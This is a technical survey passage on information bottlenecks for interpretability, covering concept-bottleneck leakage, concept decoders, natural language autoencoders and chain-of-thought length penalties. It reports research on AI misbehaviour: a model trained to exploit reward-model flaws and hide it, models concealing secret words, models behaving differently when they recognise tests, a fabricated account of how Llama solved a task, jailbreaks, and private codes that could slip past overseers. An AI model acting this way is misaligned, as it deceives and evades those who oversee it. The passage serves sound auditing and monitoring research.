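Here p(zⱼ|x) is the distribution of the noisy unit for one input, and q(zⱼ|cⱼ) is a guess at its distribution from the concept label alone. If two inputs share a label but give the unit different distributions, q can't match both, so the penalty is above zero.

Almudévar and colleagues make both distributions Gaussian. The encoder gives the unit a mean μⱼ(x) and a variance σₓ², and the guess has a mean g(cⱼ) and a variance σ_q². For a single unit, the divergence is

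½ [σₓ²/σ_q² + (μⱼ(x) − g(cⱼ))²/σ_q² − 1 + ln(σ_q²/σₓ²)]

Both variances are fixed, so training can change only the squared difference. With both set to 1, as in their experiments, the other terms cancel and leave

½ (μⱼ(x) − g(cⱼ))²

The target value g(cⱼ) is 3 if a yes-or-no concept is present and −3 if it is absent. A concept with several categories gets a fixed vector for each one. If a concept is present and its unit has a mean of 2, the penalty is 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits. The full loss is

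prediction loss + α · Σ concept loss + β · Σ ½ (μⱼ(x) − g(cⱼ))²

where β is the weight that the paper calls γ.

Suppose a unit still leaks slightly, with a mean of 3.2 when a and s are both 1 and 2.8 when only a is 1. The penalty is 0.02 nats, close to the information the noisy unit carries about s. As with the VIB, only the noise limits the leak, so a system that passes on the exact mean would reveal s completely. Interventions are simpler than in the standard model because switching a concept on means setting its unit to 3, the value training also gives it for every input with that concept.

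### How much leakage the penalty removes

To test for leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left known attributes off the concept list and measured how much information about them the units still carried. They trained one classifier to predict a missing attribute from the true concept labels, and another to predict it from both the labels and the units. Leakage is the second classifier's improvement over the first, as a share of the attribute's entropy. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls this kind of quantity usable conditional information, meaning the information a reader can use in Z beyond what another variable provides.

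The table gives the leakage of task-relevant attributes, followed by task accuracy. MPI3D contains images of objects that vary in shape, colour and position. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species.

| Model | MPI3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0%, 100.0% | 19.8%, 72.1% | 3.8%, 77.4% |
| Standard concept bottleneck | 28.1%, 99.9% | 18.5%, 73.8% | 3.8%, 77.6% |
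| Autoregressive | 28.2%, 24.2% | 18.2%, 68.9% | 3.9%, 75.5% |
| Stochastic | 24.3%, 24.2% | 18.3%, 62.3% | 3.6%, 73.5% |
| Minimal, low β | 10.7%, 92.7% | 18.0%, 72.4% | 3.4%, 78.3% |
| Minimal, high β | 0.0%, 24.9% | 17.6%, 70.5% | 2.4%, 73.5% |

The clearest results are on MPI3D, where several models that rely only on the concepts reach about 24% accuracy. Most of the standard model's 99.9% accuracy therefore comes from information outside its concept list, so its explanations would leave out most of what determines its answers. Almudévar and colleagues argue that their model's lower accuracy isn't a flaw, because it shows that predictions rely less on unnamed information. This is reasonable for auditing, but a model with 25% accuracy has little other use.

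The penalty removed much less leakage on photographs. On CIFAR-10, leakage fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy dropped 3.3 points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult on varied data. Mistakes in the units may be part of the reason, since concept accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 85% and which mistakes a unit makes depends on other features of the image. The penalty lowered concept accuracy by at most half a point on the three photographic datasets.

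Much of the leakage occurs because the task needs the missing information, but not all of it. In MPI3D, the standard model also kept 7.4% of the information about an object's vertical position, which was irrelevant to the task. The minimal model removed all of that information even at low β, since keeping it had no benefit.

The autoregressive and stochastic models extend the hard concept bottleneck, which rounds each predicted concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the label predictor. The autoregressive version predicts concepts one after another, and the stochastic version models how they vary together. This restriction is applied after the representation, so it limits what the label predictor can use but leaves the representation nearly as leaky as before. That may be enough for someone auditing only the final decision, but not for someone who reads the representation or reuses it for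 another purpose.

These differences also affected interventions. Correcting several concepts in the standard model sometimes increased errors. The autoregressive and stochastic versions were more reliable, and the minimal model with a low or medium β did best, especially when people corrected only some of the concepts. On a fifth dataset, of animal photographs, all the models leaked little and responded to corrections almost identically.

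### Penalising everything the concepts carry

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* penalises I(X;C), all the information that the predicted concepts carry about the input, and rewards the information they carry about the target. This objective is blunter than the minimal model's because it penalises a unit that stores only a by 1 bit, while the minimal model's gives that unit no penalty. If the unit also stores s and the target depends on s, the reward for predicting the target favours keeping the leaked bit s as much as the legitimate bit a.

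The reported results are nevertheless good. One version of the regulariser uses an entropy bound, and the other estimates mutual information directly. The second version raised a standard model's accuracy on bird species from 70.8% to 72.6%. On aPY, a dataset of everyday objects and animals, it raised accuracy from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of a network without concepts. Results on animal photographs were mixed. As more concepts were corrected, the regularised models improved steadily, while the standard ones got worse partway through.

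The study measured leakage with an impurity score, which compares how much the units reveal about each other's concepts with how much the true labels do. For the standard model on bird photographs, the score fell from 4.69 to 2.00. For a hard model whose label predictor was trained separately, it fell only from 3.77 to 3.69.

It is less clear that compression caused these improvements. In some cases the unregularised models compressed the input more than the regularised ones did. A test of six values of β was inconclusive. The regularised models also needed small changes to the original design, which may have helped. The gain on aPY is also hard to interpret, because the average concept accuracy hardly changed. The label predictor may have used the concepts better, but more leakage would also raise label accuracy.

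### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Both remedies depend on a complete list of concepts, meaning that once the concepts are known, the input adds no information about the target, or I(Y;X|C) = 0. When *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* removed the most predictive half of the bird concepts, the impurity score rose from 4.69 to 16.29 for the standard model and from 2.00 to 13.23 for the regularised model. Removing the concepts therefore increased leakage far more than the regulariser reduced it.

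The labels also have to be right. With correct concepts, the regularised model's average accuracy over a series of interventions was 64.6%, against 54.4% for the standard model. Replacing 64 concepts with noise eliminated this advantage, lowering the figures to 29.3% and 32.1%. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Almudévar and colleagues, a language model proposed the attributes and an image-and-text model labelled them, so a penalty that ties a unit to these labels also trains it to reproduce the labelling errors.

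Espinosa Zarlenga argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. For example, a classifier that must recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales will either leak information or make mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to interventions, and proposes training the model to predict the target well when all its concepts are set to their true values.

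This is a sensible aim for a user who wants correct answers, but it doesn't help an overseer identify the leaked information. A shortcut such as a hospital's watermark could pass both tests. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate worry but treats them as a problem of neural networks in general. The paper also argues that if the list of concepts is incomplete, a model's predictions can't be fully explained even without leakage. That claim seems too strong for a hard bottleneck, where anyone can reproduce the prediction from the binary concepts, even if the prediction is inaccurate.

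As a compromise, Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding one unlabelled unit for everything the task needs but the list omits, though they haven't tested it. An overseer could then switch that unit off and see which decisions depend on it.

Another response is to look for the missing concepts. *AnyBottle* compares its concept model with a more accurate black-box one. In each round, it finds the inputs on which the two models' outputs differ most and the parts of those inputs that only the black box uses. It then adds to the concept model the sparse-autoencoder feature that best explains the remaining error.

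*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) looks for contradictions between known concepts instead. For a traveller on the Earth's surface, moving closer to the North Pole means moving away from the South Pole. Digging down shortens both distances, which makes no sense to someone without the concept of depth. The method searches for sparse-autoencoder features that disturb the relation between two known concepts in this way. In simulations, it distinguished a round world from a flat one, but only when it weighted each direction by its effect on the task.

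### A procedure for finding hidden information

The search for hidden information should begin after compression or removal has finished. The evaluator freezes the encoder and trains new models, called readers, to recover the information from examples not used to train the encoder, repeating this with several random seeds. The score of an adversary used during the encoder's training can't replace this test. The readers should range from a linear probe to large neural networks and, for language models, include a decoder that generates free-form answers. The search is incomplete if the amount of usable information is still rising at the largest reader size or the largest number of training examples.

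A negative result is more convincing if the same readers can find information the evaluator has planted. The evaluator can add a test bit to Z, both as a plain value and in scrambled form, at the strength of the smallest leak that would matter. Song and Shmatikov's translator is also worth trying because it recovered attributes that direct attacks missed. For a language model that has undergone unlearning, the evaluator should fine-tune it briefly on related examples and compare the result with a model that never had the knowledge.

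A strong probe can also mislead by memorising labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check for this. Each word in a control task gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. If a probe scores 92% on a real property and 90% on the control, its success is weak evidence of how the network organises that property. This matters less when checking whether any information remains, because success on genuinely new inputs is enough to show that it does.

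For a model with named concepts, the evaluator can leave some labelled attributes out of the concept list and measure how much the units reveal about them beyond what the true concepts reveal. Without such labels, the impurity score is a reasonable substitute. Across the five datasets of Almudévar and colleagues, its rank correlation with measured leakage was between 0.66 and 0.90.

Interventions can then show whether the model uses the leaked information. The evaluator takes two inputs that share a concept and swaps the values of that concept's unit between them. If the unit carries only its concept, the predictions shouldn't change. In the earlier example, swapping 0.99 and 0.91 would leave a unchanged but reverse the prediction for s. Next, the evaluator sets every unit to a fixed value that depends only on the true value of its concept. Two inputs with the same concepts should then give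 the same output. If they don't, information is reaching the output by another route.

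## Explaining activations through a narrow channel of words or concepts

A bottleneck can also sit outside the model that an overseer wants to understand. A separate tool turns the model's activations into a short message for the overseer, either a list of concepts or a few sentences of English. A second network then has to answer questions, or rebuild the activations, from that message alone. This kind of compression doesn't change the model, but the message can be incomplete or false.

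The idea is older than the current methods. A 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, discussed compressing a predictor's state as a possible way to get truthful answers. The distilled-representations agenda later proposed compressing a network's internal state into a form people can read.

### A short list of concepts

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built such a tool for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. It works in four steps:

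1. Take Llama's activation for each token at layer 15, a vector of 4,096 numbers.
2. Score 32,768 concepts with a single linear layer, keep the 16 highest scores and set the rest to zero.
3. Convert the remaining scores back into a vector of 4,096 numbers.
4. Give these vectors and a question in English to the decoder, a copy of Llama with a small set of extra trainable weights, which writes an answer.

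The encoder (steps 1 to 3) doesn't receive the question, so it has to pick concepts that help with many different questions. The decoder's only information about the activations is the 16 concepts chosen for each token and their scores. Naming 16 concepts out of 32,768 takes about 196 bits, but nothing in the training stops the scores from carrying extra information, as with the concept unit that encoded s in its second decimal place.

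Training has two stages. In the first, which needs no labels, Huang and colleagues cut web text into passages of 48 tokens. Llama reads the first 32 tokens, the encoder compresses its activations on the last 16 of those, and the decoder uses the result to predict the final 16 tokens of the passage. In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing in the top 16 for any token, so the researchers added a loss term that moves unused concepts towards the current activation, which kept over 90% in use. In the second stage, they froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about Llama's assumptions about a user, such as the user's job or marital status.

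Age and gender were left out of the second stage as a test. With enough pretraining, the decoder was about as accurate on these as LatentQA, an earlier method with the same kind of decoder but no bottleneck. A version that used a frozen sparse autoencoder as its encoder did poorly, which suggests that the concepts and the decoder need to be trained together.

Other tests concerned things that Llama doesn't report. Some used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. When a jailbreak presented the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful action in 50% of cases, compared with less than 30% for every other method, including asking Llama. In another test, Llama had to find a large prime number and received the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards how it had found the number, Llama tended to make up a clever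 trick it had used, while decoders that read its activations tended to reveal the hint.

The bottleneck also hurt performance on some tasks. Removing it after training more than tripled the decoder's success on the most complicated jailbreak, and the version without it did best on the prime numbers. Yet this decoder, having been trained with the bottleneck, outperformed LatentQA, which never had one. Huang and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck had forced the decoder to attend to finer-grained concepts. If so, compression was more useful for training the decoder than for conveying information to it.

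An overseer can also trace each answer to a short list of concepts, but the list helps only if the concepts are described accurately. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, it typically cited the user's safety, whereas the decoder attributed the refusal to legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentions legal contexts. That description also covers full stops and references to future events, so it is weak support for the decoder's explanation. The evidence is stronger for Llama's frequent error of answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of such comparisons, and Meng and colleagues had found in 2024 that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error.

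### Natural language autoencoders

A fixed list can't express a concept that isn't on it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the list with ordinary English. The method, developed at Anthropic, uses two copies of the model being explained. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation of it, usually four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, is cut off at the layer the activation came from and produces an approximation of the activation from the explanation. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

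If h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the rebuilt one, training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser's output is sampled text, which doesn't provide a gradient, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward for a smaller error. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

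1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from its mean)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean activation every time, and a score of 1 is perfect. At 0.7, the error is 30% of what guessing the mean would give.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. An explanation can be nearly 500 tokens long, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 it can encode over 8,000 bits. The channel is therefore narrow only if the text has to remain natural English.

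Two additions keep it that way. The first is a warm start before reinforcement learning, in which the verbaliser and reconstructor learn from Claude Opus 4.5's descriptions of what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of text snippets. The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the verbaliser's current output distribution and its output distribution after the warm start. This penalty resembles the rate term in a variational bottleneck, with the warm-started verbaliser as the prior.

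The warm start alone typically explained 30 to 40% of the variance, and full training raised this to 60 to 80%. The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and explaining a single activation takes about 500 output tokens.

### What the explanations found in audits

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the answer began, and in one case before any plausible cue in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and later found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language.

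The reconstructor also lets researchers test an explanation by intervention. They edit the text, rebuild an activation from each version, and add the difference to the model's activations. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation of a half-finished couplet changed the rhyme about half the time. In another test, the prompt asked for an odd number but the system instructions rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers much more common. This is better evidence than the rhyme test, because the edit didn't contain the new answer. But the original behaviour was fragile and didn't appear in the public version of the model.

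In a controlled audit, a language-model agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal this. The agent had to discover that the model knew that its odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, exploited those flaws. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without access to the training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made that possible, and sparse autoencoders didn't help.

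The results depended on the layer. An autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model named individual habits but not their connection to reward models. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already held some knowledge of the flaws. A company auditing its own model would start from a copy too, but the explanations can then reflect the verbaliser's knowledge as well as the activation.

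### Evaluation awareness and its controls

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. To look for unstated recognition in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a grader read the explanation of each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any explanation referred to a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations. Because a single flagged explanation is enough, a grader that wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts, so the controls are essential.

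As a first control, the researchers ran the method on 50 coding transcripts from real use. It flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 Opus 4.6 never mentioned being tested. As a second control, they steered the model with a direction associated with being tested. Adding the direction raised the measure on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure. Third, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within noise.

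The method also missed cases in a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail. The explanations showed less evidence of awareness than the model's own text did, and even the explanations of tokens right next to an explicit statement of suspicion didn't mention the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the controls establish only that something in the activations differs between tests and real use. A representation of artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way as a belief about being tested. The objection is strongest for the rewritten prompts, since making a prompt realistic also makes it less artificial. It is weaker for steering, which leaves the prompt unchanged, but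 a direction taken from a sentence about testing could make an explanation mention testing without changing any belief. The objection matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the model believed, but hardly at all to someone choosing the more realistic of two evaluations.

### Looking for hidden codes

The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code that a person would misread. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewording explanations without changing their meaning. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points and translating them into French caused only small drops in variance explained, and the drops didn't grow during training. Short summaries caused a larger drop, as expected, because they leave information out.

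The warm start seems important here. In some early runs without it, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough optimisation pressure would probably produce hidden codes eventually, though they haven't seen this in their main runs. A pass on the paraphrase test therefore applies only to the particular trained autoencoder tested, and an overseer would have to repeat the test after any further training.

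Independent tests gave mixed results. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, had an outside model reword explanations from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. The median rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as swapping in another conversation's explanation did. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far, so any shared convention seems to concern word order more than word choice. But one rewording in 20 moved it more than 25% as far, and nobody could tell which ones by reading them.

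*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) did find codes in experiments with toy models that read artificial stories with known facts. Dingeto changed one claim at a time and called the claim grounded if the reconstruction got worse. A false claim that is grounded is a sign of a code, because the reconstructor depends on untrue wording. Such codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. When Dingeto switched to a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's output, the share of grounded claims in the coded positions fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. Codes may form more easily in these toy models, where every explanation fills slots in a template. Swapping the reconstructor is still a useful addition to paraphrasing, because it directly tests whether the meaning is private to the pair.

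### False details and better reconstruction

Confabulation, the invention of false details, is a more immediate problem than hidden codes. For example, an explanation of a text about Korean history might name a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting true claims from an explanation also hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat during training, although they had expected it to fall because true claims helped reconstruction more.

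In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained the method on three smaller open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. A judge model split each explanation into claims and checked them against the source text. As reconstruction improved, a reader got better at answering questions about the source from the explanation alone, but the share of unsupported or contradicted claims also rose. An index combining this share with the number of writing defects correlated with variance explained at between 0.78 and 0.96. In explanations from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted.

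Some of those claims may concern what the model expected to come next, which can't be checked against the source, but that is unlikely to explain the whole result. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) had their judge skip any claim it couldn't settle and give partial credit for the rest. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of plausible claims still fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% after training. They also quote much better figures for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 autoencoder, with 64% of its claims about themes plausible, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Yet it explained less of the variance than theirs (0.61 against 0.70), so variance explained is a poor guide to which of two autoencoders is more truthful.

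Zhang and Turner also tried a warm start based on falsehoods, in which they told Claude to make every statement about the text untrue. The results were:

| Warm start | Variance explained after warm start | Variance explained after full training | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's honest guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Claude's deliberate falsehoods | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

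An autoencoder whose explanations were almost entirely false could reconstruct activations nearly as well as the ordinary one. One likely reason is that Claude still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word carries much of the information. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which describes the end of the text, reached 0.67. The false statements may also have been related to the text in ways the reconstructor could learn. For example, a claim about Portuguese fishing villages is wrong for a passage about Latin American textiles, but the reconstructor can still use it if such claims tend to go with such passages.

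Training did remove useless content. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to each of Claude's guesses, reinforcement learning eliminated it within 100 updates. So the method corrects a warm start that contains useless text, but not one with false statements that carry information.

### Picking out an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that this is a flaw in the test itself. In their example, an explanation claims that an activation occurs with apologetic vocabulary and that it reflects the model's choice to break bad news gently. The first claim helps to distinguish the activation from others, while the second describes what it does. If the first claim is enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the second or replacing it with a false one doesn't change the score. If the second claim does affect the score, it does so by moving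 the rebuilt vector closer to or further from the original, whether or not the claim is true.

Denamganaï's experiment measured something similar for claims that can be checked against the conversation. It treated the verbaliser's explanation as true and compared it with false alternatives. The reconstructor turned each text into a vector, and the text whose vector was closer to the original activation won. The verbaliser's explanation won all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations. But when an outside model changed a single claim, for instance from "trademark" to "copyright", the original won only 60.2% of the time over 35 conversations, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, which includes chance.

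The rebuilt vector already misses the original activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word to make a claim false moves the rebuilt vector by 1.6 degrees, but almost at right angles to the existing error, so the error grows only to about √(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true raised the error by an average of 1.78 degrees, so the score penalised it about 30 times as heavily as the false claim.

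The 60.2% figure calls for some caution because Denamganaï had to assume that the original explanation was true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims in explanations from the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder were unsupported or contradicted. If an edit replaced one false claim with another, even a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer the original. A better test would use only claims already checked against the conversation.

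Dingeto's audit supports the same conclusion without that assumption. When Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder one at a time, the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because the test often missed content that the activation was known to encode, but even four times that figure would be under 10%. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it depended mostly on the general topic.

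Part of the problem may be that a single activation keeps the topic of a passage but loses many of its details, since probes recovered the topic about three times as accurately as specific facts. If so, a truthful explanation would leave those details out, but the verbaliser fills them in.

Information that passes through the channel can still be useful. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined the activations of three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and gave the result to released verbalisers for four open models. The explanations contained the expected fourth word 80% to 87% of the time and hardly ever the subtracted one. The researchers also studied models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. For most of these models, explaining the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned model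 and the original revealed the word. In both tests, the answer was a single word that someone could check. On the harder task of detecting models with broadly misaligned behaviour, the method did better than a baseline that uses only outputs but worse than the best specialised methods.

### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues traced part of the trouble to what the reconstruction reward can register. Many different activations may fit the same explanation, and the reconstructor has to return a single vector. If μ is the average of the activations that fit, the lowest expected error is

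2 − 2‖μ‖

so only the average matters. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that narrows it to left or right provides 1 bit of information. But left and right average to zero, as do all four directions together, so the lowest expected error is 2 with or without the explanation, and the verbaliser gets no credit for that bit.

The proposed remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and has it remove the noise. Suppose the activation points right and the noisy copy points between right and up. Without the explanation, the best guess is also between the two. With it, the reconstructor can rule out up and recover the true direction. The reward adds up the denoising error over many noise levels, which approximates a lower bound on how probable the activation is given the explanation. In the example,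 the explanation now receives a reward of about 0.69 nats, which is its full 1 bit.

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard | Same, Flow-NLA | Writing defects per explanation, standard | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

Readers could answer questions about the source roughly equally well with either method. Predictions of whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification got slightly worse for two of the three models.

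This is an improvement, but most claims remain unsupported. Under Flow-NLA, the share of unsupported claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start, so the method mainly keeps training from making confabulation worse. It doesn't resolve Šekrst and Geld's objection, because the reward still depends on how well the text predicts the activation. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the method may still reward unsupported wording. Checking claims against the source during training would penalise false details directly, but they point out that it would also push explanations away from what the activation alone contains.

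### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto changed the target model instead. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear classifiers to one of the model's layers during training and has them predict chosen facts about the text, such as which words occurred recently. The model minimises

prediction loss + w · classifier loss

where w sets how much readability counts. In the terms of the information bottleneck, this adds the chosen facts to the target, with the extra condition that a linear probe must be able to read them. It increases their usable information, whereas a penalty on I(X;Z) would tend to remove them.

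In the toy stories, new verbalisers trained on such a model stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small real language model, a fresh probe could detect 64 chosen words almost perfectly, and prediction loss rose by 0.01 nats, which was within noise. But only about 44% of the words a new verbaliser reported were in the text, compared with 6% for the control. Larger reconstructors and direct rewards for truth didn't fix this.

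The probe was more reliable than the verbaliser, so Dingeto used it to check the verbaliser's explanations. In one test, an adversary replaced a true word in an explanation with a false one, choosing the change that worsened the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87% of the penalty a false word would otherwise incur. The probe still separated true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same kind of probe scored 0.51 on the control model.

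For chosen facts, then, RECAP gives an overseer a check that doesn't depend on the reconstruction score. It has clear limits:

- It covers only facts that someone has chosen in advance. On other words, the probe did no better than on the control model.
- It has to be part of training. Without the extra classifiers, readability faded within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.
- The choice of target matters. With 512 rare words, the first version of the classifier got a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, while a fresh probe could read nothing.
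- The model may store a fact without using it. Altering the activations at the layer in question barely changed the model's behaviour.

Because of the last limit, RECAP doesn't answer Šekrst and Geld's question of what an activation does. It also lacks the main advantage of free-form explanations, which can suggest possibilities nobody had thought to look for, as with the model that answered in Russian. Researchers could use such explanations to decide what to probe for, but a probe can verify a suggested property only if the model stores that property in a form the probe can read.

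### Using an explanation as evidence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat explanations as hypotheses to confirm by other means. Šekrst and Geld agree, but note that confirmation is hardest where overseers most need it. A wrong claim about a text is easy to catch, but when a production model is suspected of deception, there is no record of its true aims to check an explanation against. They propose three conditions for relying on an explanation. An independent test must be able to refute it, claims that locate an activation must be kept separate from claims about what it does, and the standard of proof must rise with how serious an error would be.

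An overseer could apply these conditions as follows:

1. Generate several explanations for neighbouring tokens, and keep the themes that recur.
2. Check every claim that the transcript can settle, and report the error rate. Šekrst and Geld suggest treating it as a minimum for claims about the model's reasoning, which are harder to check.
3. Replace each important claim with a plausible false one and rebuild the activation. If the reconstruction error barely changes, the score doesn't support the claim.
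4. If the rebuilt activation does change, write down how the model's behaviour should change, then add the difference to its activations and compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size.
5. Give the transcript, without any activations, to another language model and ask it the same questions. If it does as well, the explanation has added nothing.

The third and fourth steps require both the verbaliser and the reconstructor, so an outside auditor would need access to both, and to the target model's activations.

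## Shortening a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another language model, can check this text for signs of cheating or of an influence the model ought to ignore. Producing the text takes time and money, so developers train models to write less of it. Whether this makes oversight harder depends on the chain of thought's monitorability and faithfulness. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a property of the model's behaviour from the chain of thought. Faithfulness is whether the chain of thought reports what produced the behaviour.

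In the notation of the information bottleneck, the prompt is X, the reasoning text is Z and the correct answer is the target Y.

### How length penalties work

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same problem, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. For mathematics the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, lowered the reward for long correct answers:

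reward = correct · [1 − α · σ((length − mean) / spread)]

Here σ is the logistic function, α sets the strength of the penalty, and the mean and spread (standard deviation) describe the lengths of the correct answers to that problem. Suppose the mean is 1,000 tokens, the spread is 200 and α is 0.2. A correct answer of 800 tokens earns 0.95, one of 1,200 tokens earns 0.85, and a wrong answer earns nothing. A correct answer of any length earns at least 0.8, so it always earns more than a wrong one. If a harder problem has a mean of 10,000 and a spread of 2,000, a correct answer of 8,000 tokens also earns 0.95. Hard problems therefore don't get a heavier penalty just because they need more text.

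Training with moderate penalties made a model with 7 billion parameters write about a third less on a standard mathematics test and lowered its accuracy by one or two points. When asked what 1 + 1 is, the original model wrote more than a page, checking the sum with blocks, set theory and Roman numerals, while a model trained with a strong penalty wrote a few lines.

Many training programs divide each answer's advantage over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel the effect of α in the formula. If every answer is correct and the rewards lie evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest answer's advantage is α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. Their ratio is √3 whatever the value of α, so a weak penalty favors short answers as much as a strong one. Arora and Zanette saw accuracy fall sharply when they used this step, and left it out.

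Other methods apply pressure differently. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three of them:

| Method | How it treats length | Pressure on an answer that is already short |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune | cuts the text off at a fixed limit, then checks for a correct answer | none |
| L1 | subtracts reward for each token above or below a target given in the prompt | towards the target, even if that means writing more |
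| Group length penalty | compares the length with other answers to the same problem | to be shorter than the others |

Some developers also weaken the penalty when accuracy drops. *Light-R1*, a system covered in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), limits the reward for brevity to keep answers from shrinking sharply early in training.

### Charging for surprising words

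These penalties are the same for every token. *Reasoning as Compression* (Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi, 2026) uses the information bottleneck to derive a penalty that depends on the token.

The ordinary bottleneck assumes that Z is the only route from the input to the prediction. A language model can look back at the prompt while it writes its answer, so its reasoning has to supply only what the prompt doesn't make readily available. Massoli and colleagues therefore use a conditional information bottleneck, which maximises

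I(Z;Y|X) − β · I(X;Z)

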